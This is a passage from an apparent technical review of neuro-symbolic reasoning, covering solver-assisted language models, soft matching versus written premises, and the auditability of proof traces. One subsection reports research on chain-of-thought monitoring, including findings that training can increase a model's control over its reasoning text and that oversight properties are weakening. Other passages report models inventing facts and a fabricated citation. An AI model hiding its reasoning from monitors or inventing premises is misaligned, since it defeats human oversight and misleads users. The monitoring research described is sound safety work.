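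Using a solver can still reduce computation. McGinness and Baumgartner paired models of under 15 billion parameters with Z3, a widely used solver. These pairs also got nearly perfect scores, with about a fifth of the computation DeepSeek R1 needed. Z3 itself took between 1 and 10 milliseconds per problem.

### Long proofs still defeat them

Wang and colleagues then generated problems with longer proofs.

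| Reasoning steps | Unaided (% correct) | With a solver (% correct) |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 95.3 | 96.0 |
| 3–5 | 90.0 | 90.7 |
| 6–9 | 78.7 | 84.0 |
| 10–13 | 66.7 | 75.0 |
| 14–17 | 59.3 | 73.7 |

On problems of 14 to 17 steps, the unaided approach kept 62.2% of the accuracy it had on the easiest problems, and the solver-assisted approach kept 76.7%. The solver makes no logical mistakes, so the solver-assisted approach's decline comes from translation, which gets harder as problems grow. Four language models classified 169 of GPT-5's unaided errors and attributed 76% to faulty inferences and 18% to invented facts. Wang and colleagues call the solver's advantage an upper bound because they generated the problems from formal logic, which may suit a solver.

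*Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog* (Al-Negheimish, Ilieva and Kim, October 2026) tests eight models on 2,400 problems written directly in Prolog, which removes the translation step. The models must decide whether a query is provable. Each predicate has only one rule, so they never have to choose between rules or backtrack. They only have to unify correctly, keep the arguments in order and continue to the end.

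Most of the eight models scored close to chance beyond a depth of 10 rules. GPT-5.5 did best. It stayed accurate up to depth 16 but fell to 67% at depth 20, where guessing would give 50%. Claude Opus 4.7 was near chance at depth 22. The SWI-Prolog interpreter solved even the largest problems in half a second.

The models usually failed by answering "unprovable" to provable queries. At depth 22, DeepSeek V4 Pro rejected 97 of 100 provable queries, wrongly claiming that the program did not support some condition. Correct answers were often accidental. GPT-5.5 correctly rejected 84 unprovable queries at that depth, but it named the missing fact in only 34 of them.

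Longer programs and longer proofs both lower accuracy. Four open models were right 99% of the time when they looked up a single fact in a short program. Their accuracy fell to 86% when the program was about 2,600 tokens long, and to 68% when they had to complete a ten-step proof in a program of that length.

These results do not show a permanent limit. Most models could write at most 64,000 tokens per answer, and Al-Negheimish and colleagues accept that a larger budget might help. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 also have stronger successors. The models had no tools. If allowed to run code, any of them could have passed the program to a Prolog interpreter, but the model would then have relied on a symbolic system.

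Neither test involves soft matching. The predicates in Al-Negheimish and colleagues' ProLong problems are arbitrary symbols, and Wang and colleagues instructed the unaided models that "Similar concepts ≠ identical concepts". In one example, GPT-5 had to judge a statement that included the claim that Teresa is mournful, when the only related premise was that she "expresses sorrow or makes art". Wang and colleagues count the model's acceptance of "mournful" as a hallucination, partly because the word never appears in the premises. A soft matcher is supposed to connect "expresses sorrow" with "mournful", although the claim would still be unproved here because of the "or".

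### Where a machine can check the answer

In formal mathematics, a program can verify every step of a finished proof. A stronger model may need less help finding the proof, but the check stays useful however strong the model is.

*When Does Structured Knowledge Help Neural Theorem Proving?* (2026) measured the effect of added knowledge on miniF2F, a set of 488 formal mathematics problems. Each model tried the problems with no extra context and with several kinds of added knowledge. Pooling all the attempts raised the number of solved problems from 205 to 241 for Goedel-8B, a small model, and from 365 to 388 for the much stronger Sonnet 4.6. Part of this gain came from the extra attempts. With the number of attempts held equal, the gain was 27 problems for Goedel-8B and 5 for Sonnet.

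A checker can also guide the search. *Hypothesis Frontier* (2026) studies first-order induction, the task of finding a logical formula that fits a set of examples. On cases that an initial symbolic search had not solved, a solver-guided system found valid formulas 13 to 21 percentage points more often than a language model did through repeated attempts, while calling the model less often.

A solver can also be used only during training. *Rewarding Novel Deductions* (Ali, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes SPRING, a method that uses a solver to grade a model's reasoning steps. It rewards steps that follow from the premises and add something the earlier steps didn't already imply, and it penalizes contradictions. On a set of logic-grid puzzles, this improved accuracy by up to 50 points over the untrained model and up to 15 over training that rewarded only the final answer. The solver therefore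 improved the model's reasoning even though the model answered without it.

All three methods need a formal statement of what counts as correct, which the recipe example lacks. Given that the stew is seafood and has a kick, a solver can confirm that it suits the diner, but no solver can determine whether Cajun food has a kick. A stronger language model is currently the most obvious way to get better judgements on such questions. It can be used as a chatbot or as the matcher inside a prover, as in LLM-TH's recovery with Llama 3.1 8B.

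Goal-Mem comes closest to testing soft matching with 2026 models. With Gemma 4 26B, it clearly outperformed other methods that also search repeatedly, but with GPT-5.4 mini its lead was slight. This is weak evidence that the advantage depends on the model. It doesn't show that the advantage disappears as models get stronger, because the test included only two models and didn't vary their strength in a controlled way.

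### Scaling and the neuro-symbolic reply

The argument for scaling is that larger or better-trained models will eventually make the symbolic component unnecessary, and the benchmarks partly support it. Adding a solver to a strong model now barely improves results on short deductions, and extra knowledge helps strong provers less than weak ones. A single model also avoids the errors that any hybrid can introduce when it translates text into logic. On recipes, where meaning matters most and the proofs are short, a large chatbot already outperformed LLM-TH in 2024.

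In *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, Belle and Marcus (2026) argue that scaling is not "all you need". They say that neural networks struggle to incorporate expert knowledge and can produce outputs that break known constraints, because they compute probabilities over possible answers. They add that logical reasoning should still work when the symbols change, but language models may do well on familiar tasks and fail on slight variations. They conclude that a separate solver is unavoidable.

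Belle and Marcus's claim about unreliability, which relies on studies from 2022 to 2025, now holds only in part. The perfect scores on fictional ProntoQA categories show that strong models can now reason over unfamiliar words, at least in short problems, but the Prolog results fit the claim better. *Hybrid Models for Natural Language Reasoning*, by Vargas Guzmán, Szymanik and Malicki, reports a related weakness in models trained to pick out the premises needed for a syllogism. The models coped reasonably well with longer chains than those in their training data, but models trained only on long chains did much worse on the short inferences that make up such chains. The paper tested FLAN-T5-base and GPT-4o-mini, which are both small, so this may not hold for current models.

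Belle and Marcus's argument about guarantees doesn't depend on how good models become. A model that is right 99.9% of the time still gives no proof that a particular answer is right, whereas a sound prover guarantees that the conclusion follows from the premises. With soft matching, however, that guarantee doesn't cover whether the bridging premises are true. Belle and Marcus describe neuro-symbolic methods as probably necessary for progress but not sufficient.

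Part of the disagreement is about what counts as neuro-symbolic. Belle and Marcus include Google DeepMind's mathematics systems AlphaGeometry and AlphaProof, along with chatbots that use a code interpreter, though they acknowledge in a footnote that it is debatable whether a Python interpreter counts in the same way as a logic solver. On this definition, both sides can claim a large model that writes and runs a Prolog program as a success.

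It's still unclear whether the model should be restricted to one match at a time. A strong model with access to a prover could instead write the missing rules itself, check them against the context and run the proof. A fair comparison would use the same 2026 model as an unaided reasoner, as a writer of rules and as a matcher, on questions with missing background knowledge. The experiments on LLM-TRes and LLM-TH compared small matchers with larger chatbots, so we can't separate the effect of restricting the model to matching from the differences between the models.

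## Is it better to match loosely or to write the missing premise down?

A system can have the language model write the missing rule, `seafood(X) if catfish(X)`, and give it to an exact solver, instead of letting `catfish(stew)` match the goal `seafood(stew)`. A soft match has the same logical effect as using its bridging premise once. But a written premise can take forms that a match can't, and a mistake in it can spread further. NELLIE already combines the two designs by writing its own decompositions during a proof and matching the pieces to its corpus.

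### Abduction

Adopting a premise because it would complete an argument is a form of abduction. The survey *Wiring the 'Why'* (Salimi, Adim et al., 2026) traces the term to the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce. In his account, someone observes a surprising fact, notices that it would be unsurprising if some hypothesis were true, and so has reason to suspect that the hypothesis is true. For example, a user who sees a browser error might suspect the Wi-Fi, but could be wrong because other faults would produce the same error. Researchers have used the word for thinking up explanations, for choosing the best one, or for both. The survey treats these as two stages of one process.

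The systems in this section use the word "abduction" a little differently. Peirce's reasoner starts from a known fact, whereas the diner does not yet know whether the stew is suitable. The system adds premises until a solver can prove either that statement or its negation. The browser's error is at least some evidence for the Wi-Fi hypothesis, but the fact that "All catfish is seafood" would settle the diner's question is not evidence that it is true. The only evidence for that premise is the model's judgement.

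### SymBa: the solver calls the model when it gets stuck

In *SymBa* (Lee and Hwang, 2024), a Prolog-style solver controls the reasoning and starts with an empty knowledge base. Suppose a text says that Alan is young and that all young people are cold, and the goal is `is(alan, cold)`.

1. The solver finds nothing that unifies with the goal, so it calls the language model. The model searches the text and picks out "All young people are cold."
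2. The model translates the sentence into `is(X, cold) if is(X, young)`. A program checks that the rule is well formed and unifies with the goal, then adds it to the knowledge base.
3. The solver applies the rule and gets stuck on `is(alan, young)`. It calls the model again, which finds and translates "Alan is young."
4. The solver completes the proof.

Matching stays exact. The model is given the goal when it translates, so it can use the goal's symbols. If the goal uses `kick` and the cookbook uses "spicy", the model can write `kick`.

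This can also hide a bridging premise. If the goal is `seafood(stew)` and the cookbook calls the stew a catfish dish, the model might translate that sentence as `seafood(stew)`. The check would pass because it covers only syntax and unification. The claim would then appear in the proof as a fact from the cookbook, with no mention of catfish.

Lee and Hwang noticed the model inventing statements to suit the goal and tried to prevent this by adding prompt examples in which nothing in the text applies. Without these examples in the search step, accuracy fell by 8.8 points on ProofWriter, a set of deduction problems, and by 29.8 points on a related set about birds and electric circuits. On a word problem about library fines, the version without these examples skipped the calculation and wrote `answer(6)`. For puzzles about family relations, Lee and Hwang supplied 39 written rules to limit the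 influence of the model's own knowledge.

SymBa is meant to fail if the text never says that catfish is seafood. Its contribution is the timing of its calls to the language model, which makes it cheap for a backward chainer. With GPT-4 Turbo, SymBa cost $27 for 300 ProofWriter questions, while LAMBADA, which also uses the model for unification, cost $222. SymBa was also more accurate, at 79.8% against 69.7%. Ordinary chain-of-thought prompting cost $8 and scored 70.5%, and on arithmetic word problems it scored 94.2% against SymBa's 63.8%.

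In SymBa, the model found the right rule about 92% of the time when the rule named a particular thing, but only 51% of the time when it contained a variable. This weakness matters for extending SymBa to background knowledge, because most common knowledge takes the form of rules with variables.

### ARGOS: a search for missing rules

ARGOS, from *A Balanced Neuro-Symbolic Approach for Commonsense Abductive Logic* (Cotnareanu, Chetelat and colleagues, 2026), lets the language model add outside knowledge. It answers true-or-false questions, and all its statements are about named things, without variables. It uses a SAT solver, a program that determines whether a set of statements can all be true together.

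1. The solver checks whether the premises imply the query or its negation. If they imply neither, it returns the backbone, meaning every simple statement that the premises prove true or false.
2. The language model answers the question five times, reasoning in writing. ARGOS accepts the majority answer if the vote is decisive enough. The required level starts at 1, which means unanimity with full confidence, and drops by 0.1 each round.
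3. Otherwise, ARGOS takes one or two statements from the backbone and asks the model what they imply. It starts with statements about the things that come up most often in the problem.
4. The model scores the resulting rule for common sense and for relevance. If both scores exceed 0.3, ARGOS adds the rule and returns to step 1.

Cotnareanu and colleagues illustrate this with a passage about the arctic fox, whose coat turns white in winter. The question is whether the coat turns white because white absorbs the sun and is warmer. In their hypothetical run, ARGOS adds three rules: if the fox turns white, it reflects the sun; if it reflects the sun, it doesn't absorb the sun; and if the white fox doesn't absorb the sun, white doesn't either. The solver can then refute the claim.

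The passage never mentions reflection. LLM-TRes could not have introduced it, because it only connects phrases already in the problem, and each connection has a single condition. Cotnareanu and colleagues object that this search "leaves out nearly all necessary information for some logic problems". Family relations are their main example. If Ann is Beth's mother and Beth is Carl's sister, then Ann is Carl's mother (ignoring half-siblings). The conclusion needs both facts, so no match between two statements can supply it.

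The experiments used six question sets that lacked background knowledge. On three of them, a majority vote of 20 answers from the model alone scored above 80%, and ARGOS did about equally well. The other three, FOLIO, CLUTRR and QUAIL, are more informative. In FOLIO, a set of human-written logic problems, annotators replaced some phrases with equivalents, such as "NBA player" with "pro basketball player". The version of CLUTRR used here asks about family relations without giving the rules that connect them. QUAIL tests reading comprehension. The table gives percent accuracy with Llama 3 8B.

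| Question set | ARGOS | ARGOS, solver only | Majority vote of 20 answers | LLM-TRes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FOLIO | 81 | 59 | 71 | 63 |
| CLUTRR | 76 | 72 | 69 | 51 |
| QUAIL | 82 | – | 68 | 60 |

The solver-only column is the most useful for comparing the two designs, because the full system can also answer by vote. LLM-TRes led solver-only ARGOS on FOLIO by about four questions out of 108, which is too few to matter. Cotnareanu and colleagues found that rules with one condition were generally enough on FOLIO. On CLUTRR, where nearly every missing rule has two conditions, ARGOS scored 72% and LLM-TRes did no better than guessing.

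The comparison doesn't test the form of the premises alone, because ARGOS works forwards from known facts and LLM-TRes works backwards from the goal. Solver-only ARGOS also had a limit of 100 proposed rules per question.

The same column shows how much ARGOS depends on its vote, which added 22 points on FOLIO. An answer reached by vote has no proof behind it, but the written rules still help because the model sees them in its prompt. With the larger Llama 3 70B, ARGOS corrected 112 CLUTRR answers that a simple majority vote got wrong, and got 35 wrong that the majority vote had right.

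The rules varied in quality. On CLUTRR, where the true family rules are available for comparison, ARGOS never added a rule that changed the correct answer. On FOLIO, a human review of 50 proposed rules found that the model's common-sense verdict was right only 76% of the time. This test is weak because the model only has to say whether a rule seems contradictory, so a doubtful rule such as "If a dish contains garlic, it has a kick" can pass.

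### Premises that people disagree about

In ARGOS, Cotnareanu and colleagues assume a single body of common sense that is consistent with the problem, and prove that the choice of premises then can't change the answer. If one set of true premises proved the query and another proved its negation, the combined premises would be inconsistent, which the assumption rules out.

*Abductive Reasoning with Probabilistic Commonsense*, by Cotnareanu, Roverato and colleagues (2026), drops this assumption. Suppose a birthday invitation doesn't mention gifts. Two guests could reason without error and still disagree about whether to bring one, because they start from different beliefs. The paper defines the abductive probability of a statement as the share of people whose beliefs, added to the premises, would prove it. Its system, PACS, estimates that share from a sample:

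abductive probability ≈ (sampled sets of beliefs that prove the statement) / (all sampled sets)

If the result is above one half, PACS answers "true". A language model produces the beliefs one at a time, each in English and then in logic. To keep the proofs short, PACS prefers the beliefs that leave the least undecided, as measured by this score:

score = (combinations of true and false still possible) × (statements not yet settled) + 1

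It follows several of the lowest-scoring paths at once and takes a majority vote over the finished ones.

PACS assigns a probability to the conclusion. LLM-TRes instead multiplies the probabilities of its matches, and Cotnareanu and colleagues criticise it for treating the matches as independent. Suppose half of all diners think garlic has a kick, and the same half think ginger does. A proof that needs both premises would convince 50% of diners, but multiplying gives 25%. Sampling whole sets of beliefs can give the right figure if the model's samples resemble real people's beliefs. The experiments don't test whether they do, because they compare PACS with answer keys, not surveys.

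With Llama 3 8B, PACS scored 82% on FOLIO and 80% on QUAIL, compared with 78% and 73% for ARGOS. Part of this lead may come from problems that were badly translated into logic. The ARGOS figures match the earlier paper's results with those problems included, and without them ARGOS scored about as well as PACS. The LLM-TRes baseline also differs between the papers. On CosmosQA, another reading test, it scored 72% in the ARGOS paper and 51% in the PACS paper, both with Llama 3 8B.

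The solver also has less control in PACS than the method's definition suggests, because a path ends when the language model outputs an answer. In one example, a parent no longer walks his daughter to the bus stop, and the question is whether this is because she is old enough to go without him. The translation is "if she is old enough, she walks out alone". But the premises already state that she walks out alone, so the conditional is true whatever her age. The premises the model added about independence and growing up contribute nothing to the proof.

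### Written premises can prove too much

In a 2025 pilot study, *In the Mood for Inference*, Noble, Blanck and Wijnholds used Zephyr 7B, a small language model, to translate pairs of sentences into logic. The theorem prover Prover9 then checked whether the first sentence in each pair entailed the second. In one condition, the model also wrote down relevant world knowledge.

On pairs that depend on word meanings, adding world knowledge raised the share of true entailments that Prover9 recognised from 1.5% to 65.3%. But its accuracy on pairs with no entailment fell from 100% to 34.8%, so the average of the two stayed at about 50%. On sentences that compare things, accuracy on entailments rose from 8.2% to 100%, while accuracy on pairs with no logical relation fell from 99% to 0%. Noble and colleagues conclude that adding world knowledge is "sometimes effective".

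Jayaweera, Yanqui and Dorr (2025), in *Commonsense on Demand*, found a similar effect without a solver. They had two larger models write a commonsense premise for each pair of sentences and then label the pair as entailment, contradiction or neutral. For example, if one sentence describes a woman with a very big grin and the other says she has been shot, the useful premise is that people who have been shot don't usually grin.

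A judge model rated 64% of gpt-oss-120b's premises on everyday scenes as good, and 44% of Llama 3.1 70B's. Adding every premise helped with contradictions but cut Llama's accuracy on neutral pairs from 57% to 32% and its overall accuracy by nearly four points. gpt-oss-120b gained two points overall despite a similar loss on neutral pairs. Using only the highly rated premises improved both models, by four and eight points. However, the judge had seen the correct labels, so a real system could not filter premises this well.

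Both results probably occur because the model sees the conclusion when it writes the premise, so it tends to write one that connects to that conclusion. ARGOS avoids this by hiding the query from the model when it proposes or scores a rule, but as a result, many of the rules don't help answer the query.

### The recipe example in both designs

The invented probabilities from the earlier recipe example show what happens when a score becomes a premise. LLM-TRes preferred Garlic Shrimp, at 0.392, to the stew, at 0.27. Suppose ARGOS used the same numbers as its common-sense scores, and every rule passed the relevance test. With a threshold of 0.3, it would add these rules:

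- if Garlic Shrimp is a shrimp dish, it is seafood (0.98)
- if Garlic Shrimp is a garlic dish, it has a kick (0.40)
- if the stew is Cajun, it has a kick (0.90)

It would reject the rule that links the stew's catfish to seafood, because 0.30 does not exceed the threshold. The solver would then prove that Garlic Shrimp suits the diner, and the stew's case would go to a vote. Both designs favour the wrong dish, but LLM-TRes gives a low score of 0.392, whereas the solver treats its conclusion as certain.

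A soft match justifies one step in one proof, but the written rule `kick(X) if cajun(X)` applies to every dish for as long as it stays in the knowledge base. If the cookbook also contains a Cajun rice with no kick, the rule contradicts it, and an exact solver can then derive anything. LLM-TRes would make the same bad match for the rice, but it would rank the explicit fact above the match. ARGOS limits the damage by writing rules about one named thing, though it still has trouble when common sense contradicts the problem. In one puzzle, Fido is either a Bengal tiger or a cat, but the model treats it as common sense that Fido is a dog. Allen and colleagues avoid general rules by having their model judge single statements, such as whether this stew has a kick.

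**Expressiveness.** A written rule can have several conditions, as in `surf_and_turf(X) if beef(X) and seafood(X)`, or an exception, as in `kick(X) if cajun(X) and not mild(X)`. A match between two phrases can't express either. Only pairwise matchers have this limit, not NELLIE or Goal-Mem. Rules in ARGOS can have at most two conditions.

Matching takes less search than writing the missing premise. If the prover has 20 known statements, a matcher can test them all against a goal in at most 20 comparisons. ARGOS could start a rule from any one statement or any pair, giving 210 possibilities, each with an open-ended choice of conclusion. It used an average of 18.4 chain-of-thought answers per question, while LLM-TRes needed only short scoring calls. When Cotnareanu and colleagues limited ARGOS to 20 such answers on the hardest CLUTRR questions, its accuracy fell from 65% to 54%. A general rule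 can make up for the extra computation later, because the solver can reuse it without calling the model.

A written premise such as "Whatever is Cajun has a kick" is easier to judge than a line pairing `cajun` with `kick` at a score of 0.90. *VeriCoT*, which uses a solver to check a model's written reasoning, states its premises in plain language for this reason. But a matcher can also state the missing rule, as LLM-TH does by printing it beside the match. Written premises are still easier to review in advance, because a person can approve a rule before any proof uses it.

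Loose matching works well when one phrase restates another or names a kind of it, especially if the system has to rank several options. Writing the premise down is better when the missing knowledge involves several conditions, known exceptions or a concept that the text never mentions. It also makes sense to write down rules that many queries will reuse, provided someone checks them. For matters of taste, such as whether garlic has a kick, PACS's sampling works better than a single fixed rule.

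A system could combine the two designs by first trying matching, which takes little compute, and having the model write a rule only when no match scores well, much as SymBa calls its model only when the solver is stuck. No published experiment seems to have tested this, or to have compared matching with premise writing while keeping the model and the search method the same. The solver-only test of ARGOS comes closest, and its result depended on whether the missing rules had one condition or two.

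## What can a person check in such a proof, and what stays hidden?

Whether a system matches loosely or writes the missing premise down, its proof rests partly on a language model's judgement. Someone who doubts the conclusion may want to check four things:

- whether each step follows the inference rule
- whether each bridging premise is true
- where each fact came from
- why the model judged a match as it did

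A proof trace helps a reader check the steps, premises and sources, but it contains almost nothing about the model's reasons.

### Reading a trace

With the invented probabilities from the earlier recipe example, LLM-TRes recommends Garlic Shrimp, although the stew is the right answer. The table shows the trace of that proof, with an added column for sources. The prover starts from the denial `not suits(garlic_shrimp)`.

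| Clause used | Source | Match | Score | Left to refute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `suits(X) if seafood(X) and kick(X)` | diner's request | exact, X = garlic_shrimp | 1 | `not seafood(garlic_shrimp) or not kick(garlic_shrimp)` |
| `shrimp(garlic_shrimp)` | cookbook | "shrimp" entails "seafood" | 0.98 | `not kick(garlic_shrimp)` |
| `garlic(garlic_shrimp)` | cookbook | "garlic" entails "kick" | 0.40 | nothing |

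A program can check the steps by writing each soft match as a rule, such as `kick(X) if garlic(X)`, and confirming that ordinary resolution produces the clause in the last column. It can also multiply the scores and confirm that the product is 0.392. If the second row had used `catfish(stew)`, the program would reject the step, because `stew` and `garlic_shrimp` are different constants.

The checker doesn't have to search, so it can be much simpler than the prover, and a different person can write it. It would catch, for example, the false contradictions that could be derived by a prover using LLM-TH's hyperresolution formula as printed.

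The bridging premises are also easy to find. They are "whatever is shrimp is seafood" and "whatever is garlic has a kick", and most readers would accept the first and doubt the second. They can't settle that doubt from the trace alone, and would have to know something about food or taste the dish. For LLM-TH's proof that sulfadiazine resolves an infection, they would need some pharmacology. Readers can use low scores to decide where to look first, but high-scoring matches also need checking, since the false premise in the proof about Mersenne primes scored 0.923.

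The source column tells the reader where to look up a fact, here whether Garlic Shrimp really contains garlic.

The table doesn't explain why the entailment model computed a score of 0.40. The score may reflect the sharpness of raw garlic, how often recipes mention garlic and chilli together, or something irrelevant. A person can probe the model, for example by changing "garlic" to "roasted garlic" to see whether the score falls. This shows what affects the score but doesn't give a reason that the person could accept or reject.

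Another option is to use a matcher that generates an explanation for its score, as LLM-TH did with Llama 3.1 8B. But the explanation is a chain of thought, which may not be what produced the score.

### In what sense the trace is faithful

An explanation is faithful if it describes what produced the answer. A proof trace is faithful because the program reached its conclusion by carrying out the recorded steps. Anyone can therefore calculate how the result would change if one of those steps changed. If the score for garlic and "kick" fell from 0.40 to 0.10, the proof score for Garlic Shrimp would fall to 0.098, and the stew would have the highest score, at 0.27.

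A faithful trace can still record a bad argument. NLProlog's trace shows that it concluded a concert hall was in Russia by treating the hall as the city of Saint Petersburg.

The trace shows why Garlic Shrimp suits the diner, but not why it was chosen over the stew. The stew lost because of its 0.30 match on catfish, and someone who reads only the winning proof will see the weak match on garlic but not that score, which appears only in the stew's proof. To audit a choice, a person needs the best proof of every option.

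Some systems also produce their final answer outside the proof. ARGOS can answer by vote. In Goal-Mem, as Liang and colleagues describe it, a language model writes the reply after the proof is complete, using the user's message, the proved goal and the supporting memories. The trace covers the proof that the Kyoto Latte fits the request, but the reply could still add an unproved claim.

### Can people rely on a written chain of thought?

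A language model generates the steps in a chain of thought before it gives the answer, but nothing forces the answer to depend on those steps. How much it depends on them is an empirical question, and it matters to AI developers because they read chains of thought to catch misbehaviour. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a position paper by researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and other organisations, called such monitoring promising but imperfect, and warned that it may be fragile.

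The evidence from 2026 mostly supports the warning. In March, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported that leading models had little control over what they wrote while reasoning, which was reassuring because a model without that control can't easily hide anything in its reasoning text. In November, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* found that reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can increase this control. It also found that as models get better at predicting text, they get better at solving problems without writing any steps. If a model doesn't need the steps, they may have little to do with its answer. OpenAI calls these measures imperfect proxies, but expects chains of thought to become harder to monitor as models become more capable.

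The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests leading models before their release, reached a similar view in May 2026. It judged that existing oversight techniques largely work well but depend on properties, such as reasoning in text, that later systems may not have. In December, the institute's report *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026) found that many of these properties are weakening, some faster than expected.

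The decline in monitorability may be partly reversible. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, describe an extra stage of training that rewards a model when its chain of thought carries information about its output. This improved monitorability in all three models they tested, whose chains of thought had become harder to monitor, for instance because training had compressed them. The written reasoning also became more consistent with the answers. However, a text can predict an answer without having produced it. A proof trace doesn't need training to link it to the conclusion, because the prover can only reach the conclusion through the steps in the trace.

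Most of this research is about catching misbehaviour, which is a different task from checking a logical argument. A chain of thought could reveal a model's plan to cheat and still leave out a premise that its answer depends on.

The same trend could also make proof traces less informative, because a trace is most useful when each match covers a small step in the reasoning. When LLM-TH matches "played in" a country directly to "submitted tax forms in" it, the reasoning in between happens inside the model, and the trace shows a single line. A strong enough model could match the description of a dish directly to "suits the diner". That trace would be faithful, but the reader would learn almost nothing from its single step.

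### Checking written steps with a prover

Another approach lets a model reason in prose, then checks the steps with a symbolic tool. *Beyond Correctness* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2025) does this with MATP.

1. GPT-4o translates the premises, the reasoning steps and the conclusion into logic.
2. The theorem prover Vampire tries to prove each step from the premises, and also tries to prove its negation. Each step is then labelled true, false or unknown.
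3. MATP collects the true steps that add something new and checks whether they are enough to settle the conclusion without the original premises.

The last check catches correct answers that the steps don't support. In one ProofWriter problem, GPT-3.5 had to decide whether Fiona is not big. It gave the right answer, but its steps concluded that Anne is big. The steps were all true but had nothing to do with Fiona. A resolution prover can't make this mistake, because its proof has to refute the negation of the goal.

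Zheng and colleagues collected 10,830 responses from ten models and labelled the steps in 600 of them by hand. The table compares MATP with two language models prompted to judge the same steps. Scores are macro F1 out of 100, which penalizes both missed errors and false alarms and weights the three labels equally. The last column shows how often MATP failed to process a response.

| Problems | MATP | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-R1 | MATP failures |
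|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProntoQA-OOD | 94.3 | 47.8 | 61.3 | 1.0% |
| ProofWriter | 91.2 | 49.4 | 42.4 | 1.2% |
| FOLIO | 84.4 | 45.2 | 37.6 | 31.9% |

The two judges are old models, so the size of MATP's lead may not hold today. The failures on FOLIO, whose sentences are closest to ordinary English, are more informative about the method. Most came from translation. In one case, GPT-4o used two different predicates for "referee observer", which broke the connection between two premises. In another, it translated "either a plant or an animal" in a way that allowed both.

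MATP is also given the correct answer to each problem, which a person with a new question would not have. If Vampire's result for the conclusion differs from that answer, MATP discards the translation and tries again, making at most three attempts in all. On FOLIO, the result differed from the answer key for 29% of the translations that Vampire could run, though a few of these mismatches came from errors in the key. Without a key, MATP would have accepted those translations.

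SymDiag tries to separate bad translation from bad reasoning by translating twice. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SymDiag*, have a language model turn each written step into Prolog directly, and again after restating it more strictly to expose hidden assumptions. If the two versions differ widely, or if a fault disappears after a harmless rewrite, SymDiag blames the translation. Otherwise it tests whether the step follows from what came before:

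step i follows if (earlier facts) ∧ (constraints) ∧ ¬(claim made in step i) has no solution

Any solution is a counterexample. Suppose a chatbot writes, "Garlic Shrimp contains garlic, so it has a kick." Nothing in the premises rules out a garlic dish with no kick, so the step fails. SymDiag can then report the counterexample and point to a missing premise, "whatever is garlic has a kick". A soft match would already have shown this premise in its trace.

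A strict checker of this kind flags every unstated premise, even if it is true. Zheng and colleagues note that even the step from "low" to "not high" needs knowledge that the premises may not contain. The checker can find the gap, but a person or another model still has to determine whether the missing premise is true.

SymDiag was tested on how well it could identify faulty reasoning in 240 hand-checked responses to questions in mathematics, logic, science and general knowledge. It reached an F1 score of 70.7, higher than any method it was compared with. This makes it useful for finding suspicious steps, but it is well short of a guarantee. The score can't be compared directly with MATP's scores, because SymDiag classified whole responses to more varied questions.

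Translation was again a large source of errors. At first, 53.4% of SymDiag's attempts passed without an error. After three rounds of feedback, 81.4% did, mostly because the system had fixed malformed Prolog.

The errors also varied with model size. Small models often left out premises or got the arithmetic wrong. GPT-OSS-20B, the largest model tested, made fewer of these errors but invented more rules. An invented rule is the written counterpart of a false bridging premise.

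Cui, Zhang and colleagues call a response "faithful" if its answer is correct and its reasoning has no detectable fault. A response can meet this definition even if the model reached its answer in some other way. A step checker can show that the written argument is valid, but the model may not have used that argument to produce the answer.

### Where the knowledge came from

*Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (Lenat and Marcus, 2023) argues that a trustworthy system should be able to answer "why?" repeatedly until it reaches basic principles or given facts, and that each fact and rule should have a known source. The paper describes a physician who asked ChatGPT for the source of an unexpected answer. ChatGPT cited a convincing article that didn't exist, attributed to real authors in a real journal. It generated the citation only when asked, whereas in a proof trace, a reference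 to the cookbook is attached to the fact before the proof begins.

Lenat and Marcus use Cyc, a reasoning system built on tens of millions of handwritten rules and facts, as their example of good practice. The work took four decades and about 2,000 person-years, and people checked each entry before adding it. In one example, a person watches their daughter take her first step, and the question is whether the person is smiling. The argument uses six general rules, such as "People love their children" and "When something makes you happy, you smile," which serve the same purpose as bridging premises. Because such rules have exceptions, Lenat and Marcus call the result a strong argument rather than a proof.

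Cyc's trace includes the source of everything it used, so a person can follow a conclusion back to rules that somebody wrote and checked. In LLM-TRes, the premise "whatever is garlic has a kick" can be traced only to the entailment model. The trace could record the model's name and version, but nobody wrote or approved the premise. Cyc also hands parts of its reasoning to more than 1,100 specialised procedures, much as theory resolution uses a background reasoner. Those procedures are ordinary algorithms, such as one for the quadratic formula, and a programmer can read them.

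But a record of sources helps only people who can access it. *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025) calls Cyc proprietary and complex, and suggests its closed nature may be one reason it had little influence on other AI research.

More generally, knowledge is easier to check and correct when it is kept in a store outside the model. A person can read the store's entries one at a time and change one without retraining anything, whereas nobody can list everything a language model has absorbed in training. If several systems share the store, they all get the correction. Soft matching offers only part of this benefit, because the facts are in the store but the bridging premises remain in the model until a proof uses them. A system could save each premise it accepts, with its score and the model's version, for people to review.

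### What the trace leaves out

The trace gives the cookbook as the source of `garlic(garlic_shrimp)`, but a language model wrote that clause from a sentence in the cookbook before the proof started. If the sentence was "Serve with garlic bread", the clause is false, and no check of the later steps will reveal this. The same model translated the diner's request. If it had left out a condition, such as "no shellfish", the proof would still look complete. The system has to store the original sentence next to each clause to make these errors visible.

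Systems that work with plain sentences avoid some of this translation, but those sentences may not be the original text either. When Goal-Mem runs on a memory system that condenses conversations, a reader who traces a proof back to its source may find another model's summary instead of what the user said.

A finished proof lists only the matches that the system accepted, so false matches are easier to find than missed ones. In LLM-TRes, even a complete log of scores would omit the clauses that the embedding shortlist left out. NELLIE's wrong answers most often occur because the search finds no proof of the right option, which leaves no proof of that option to inspect. Goal-Mem passes its failed decompositions back to the language model so that the model won't repeat them, but a list of failed subgoals doesn't show which memory the model rejected or whether it was right to do so.

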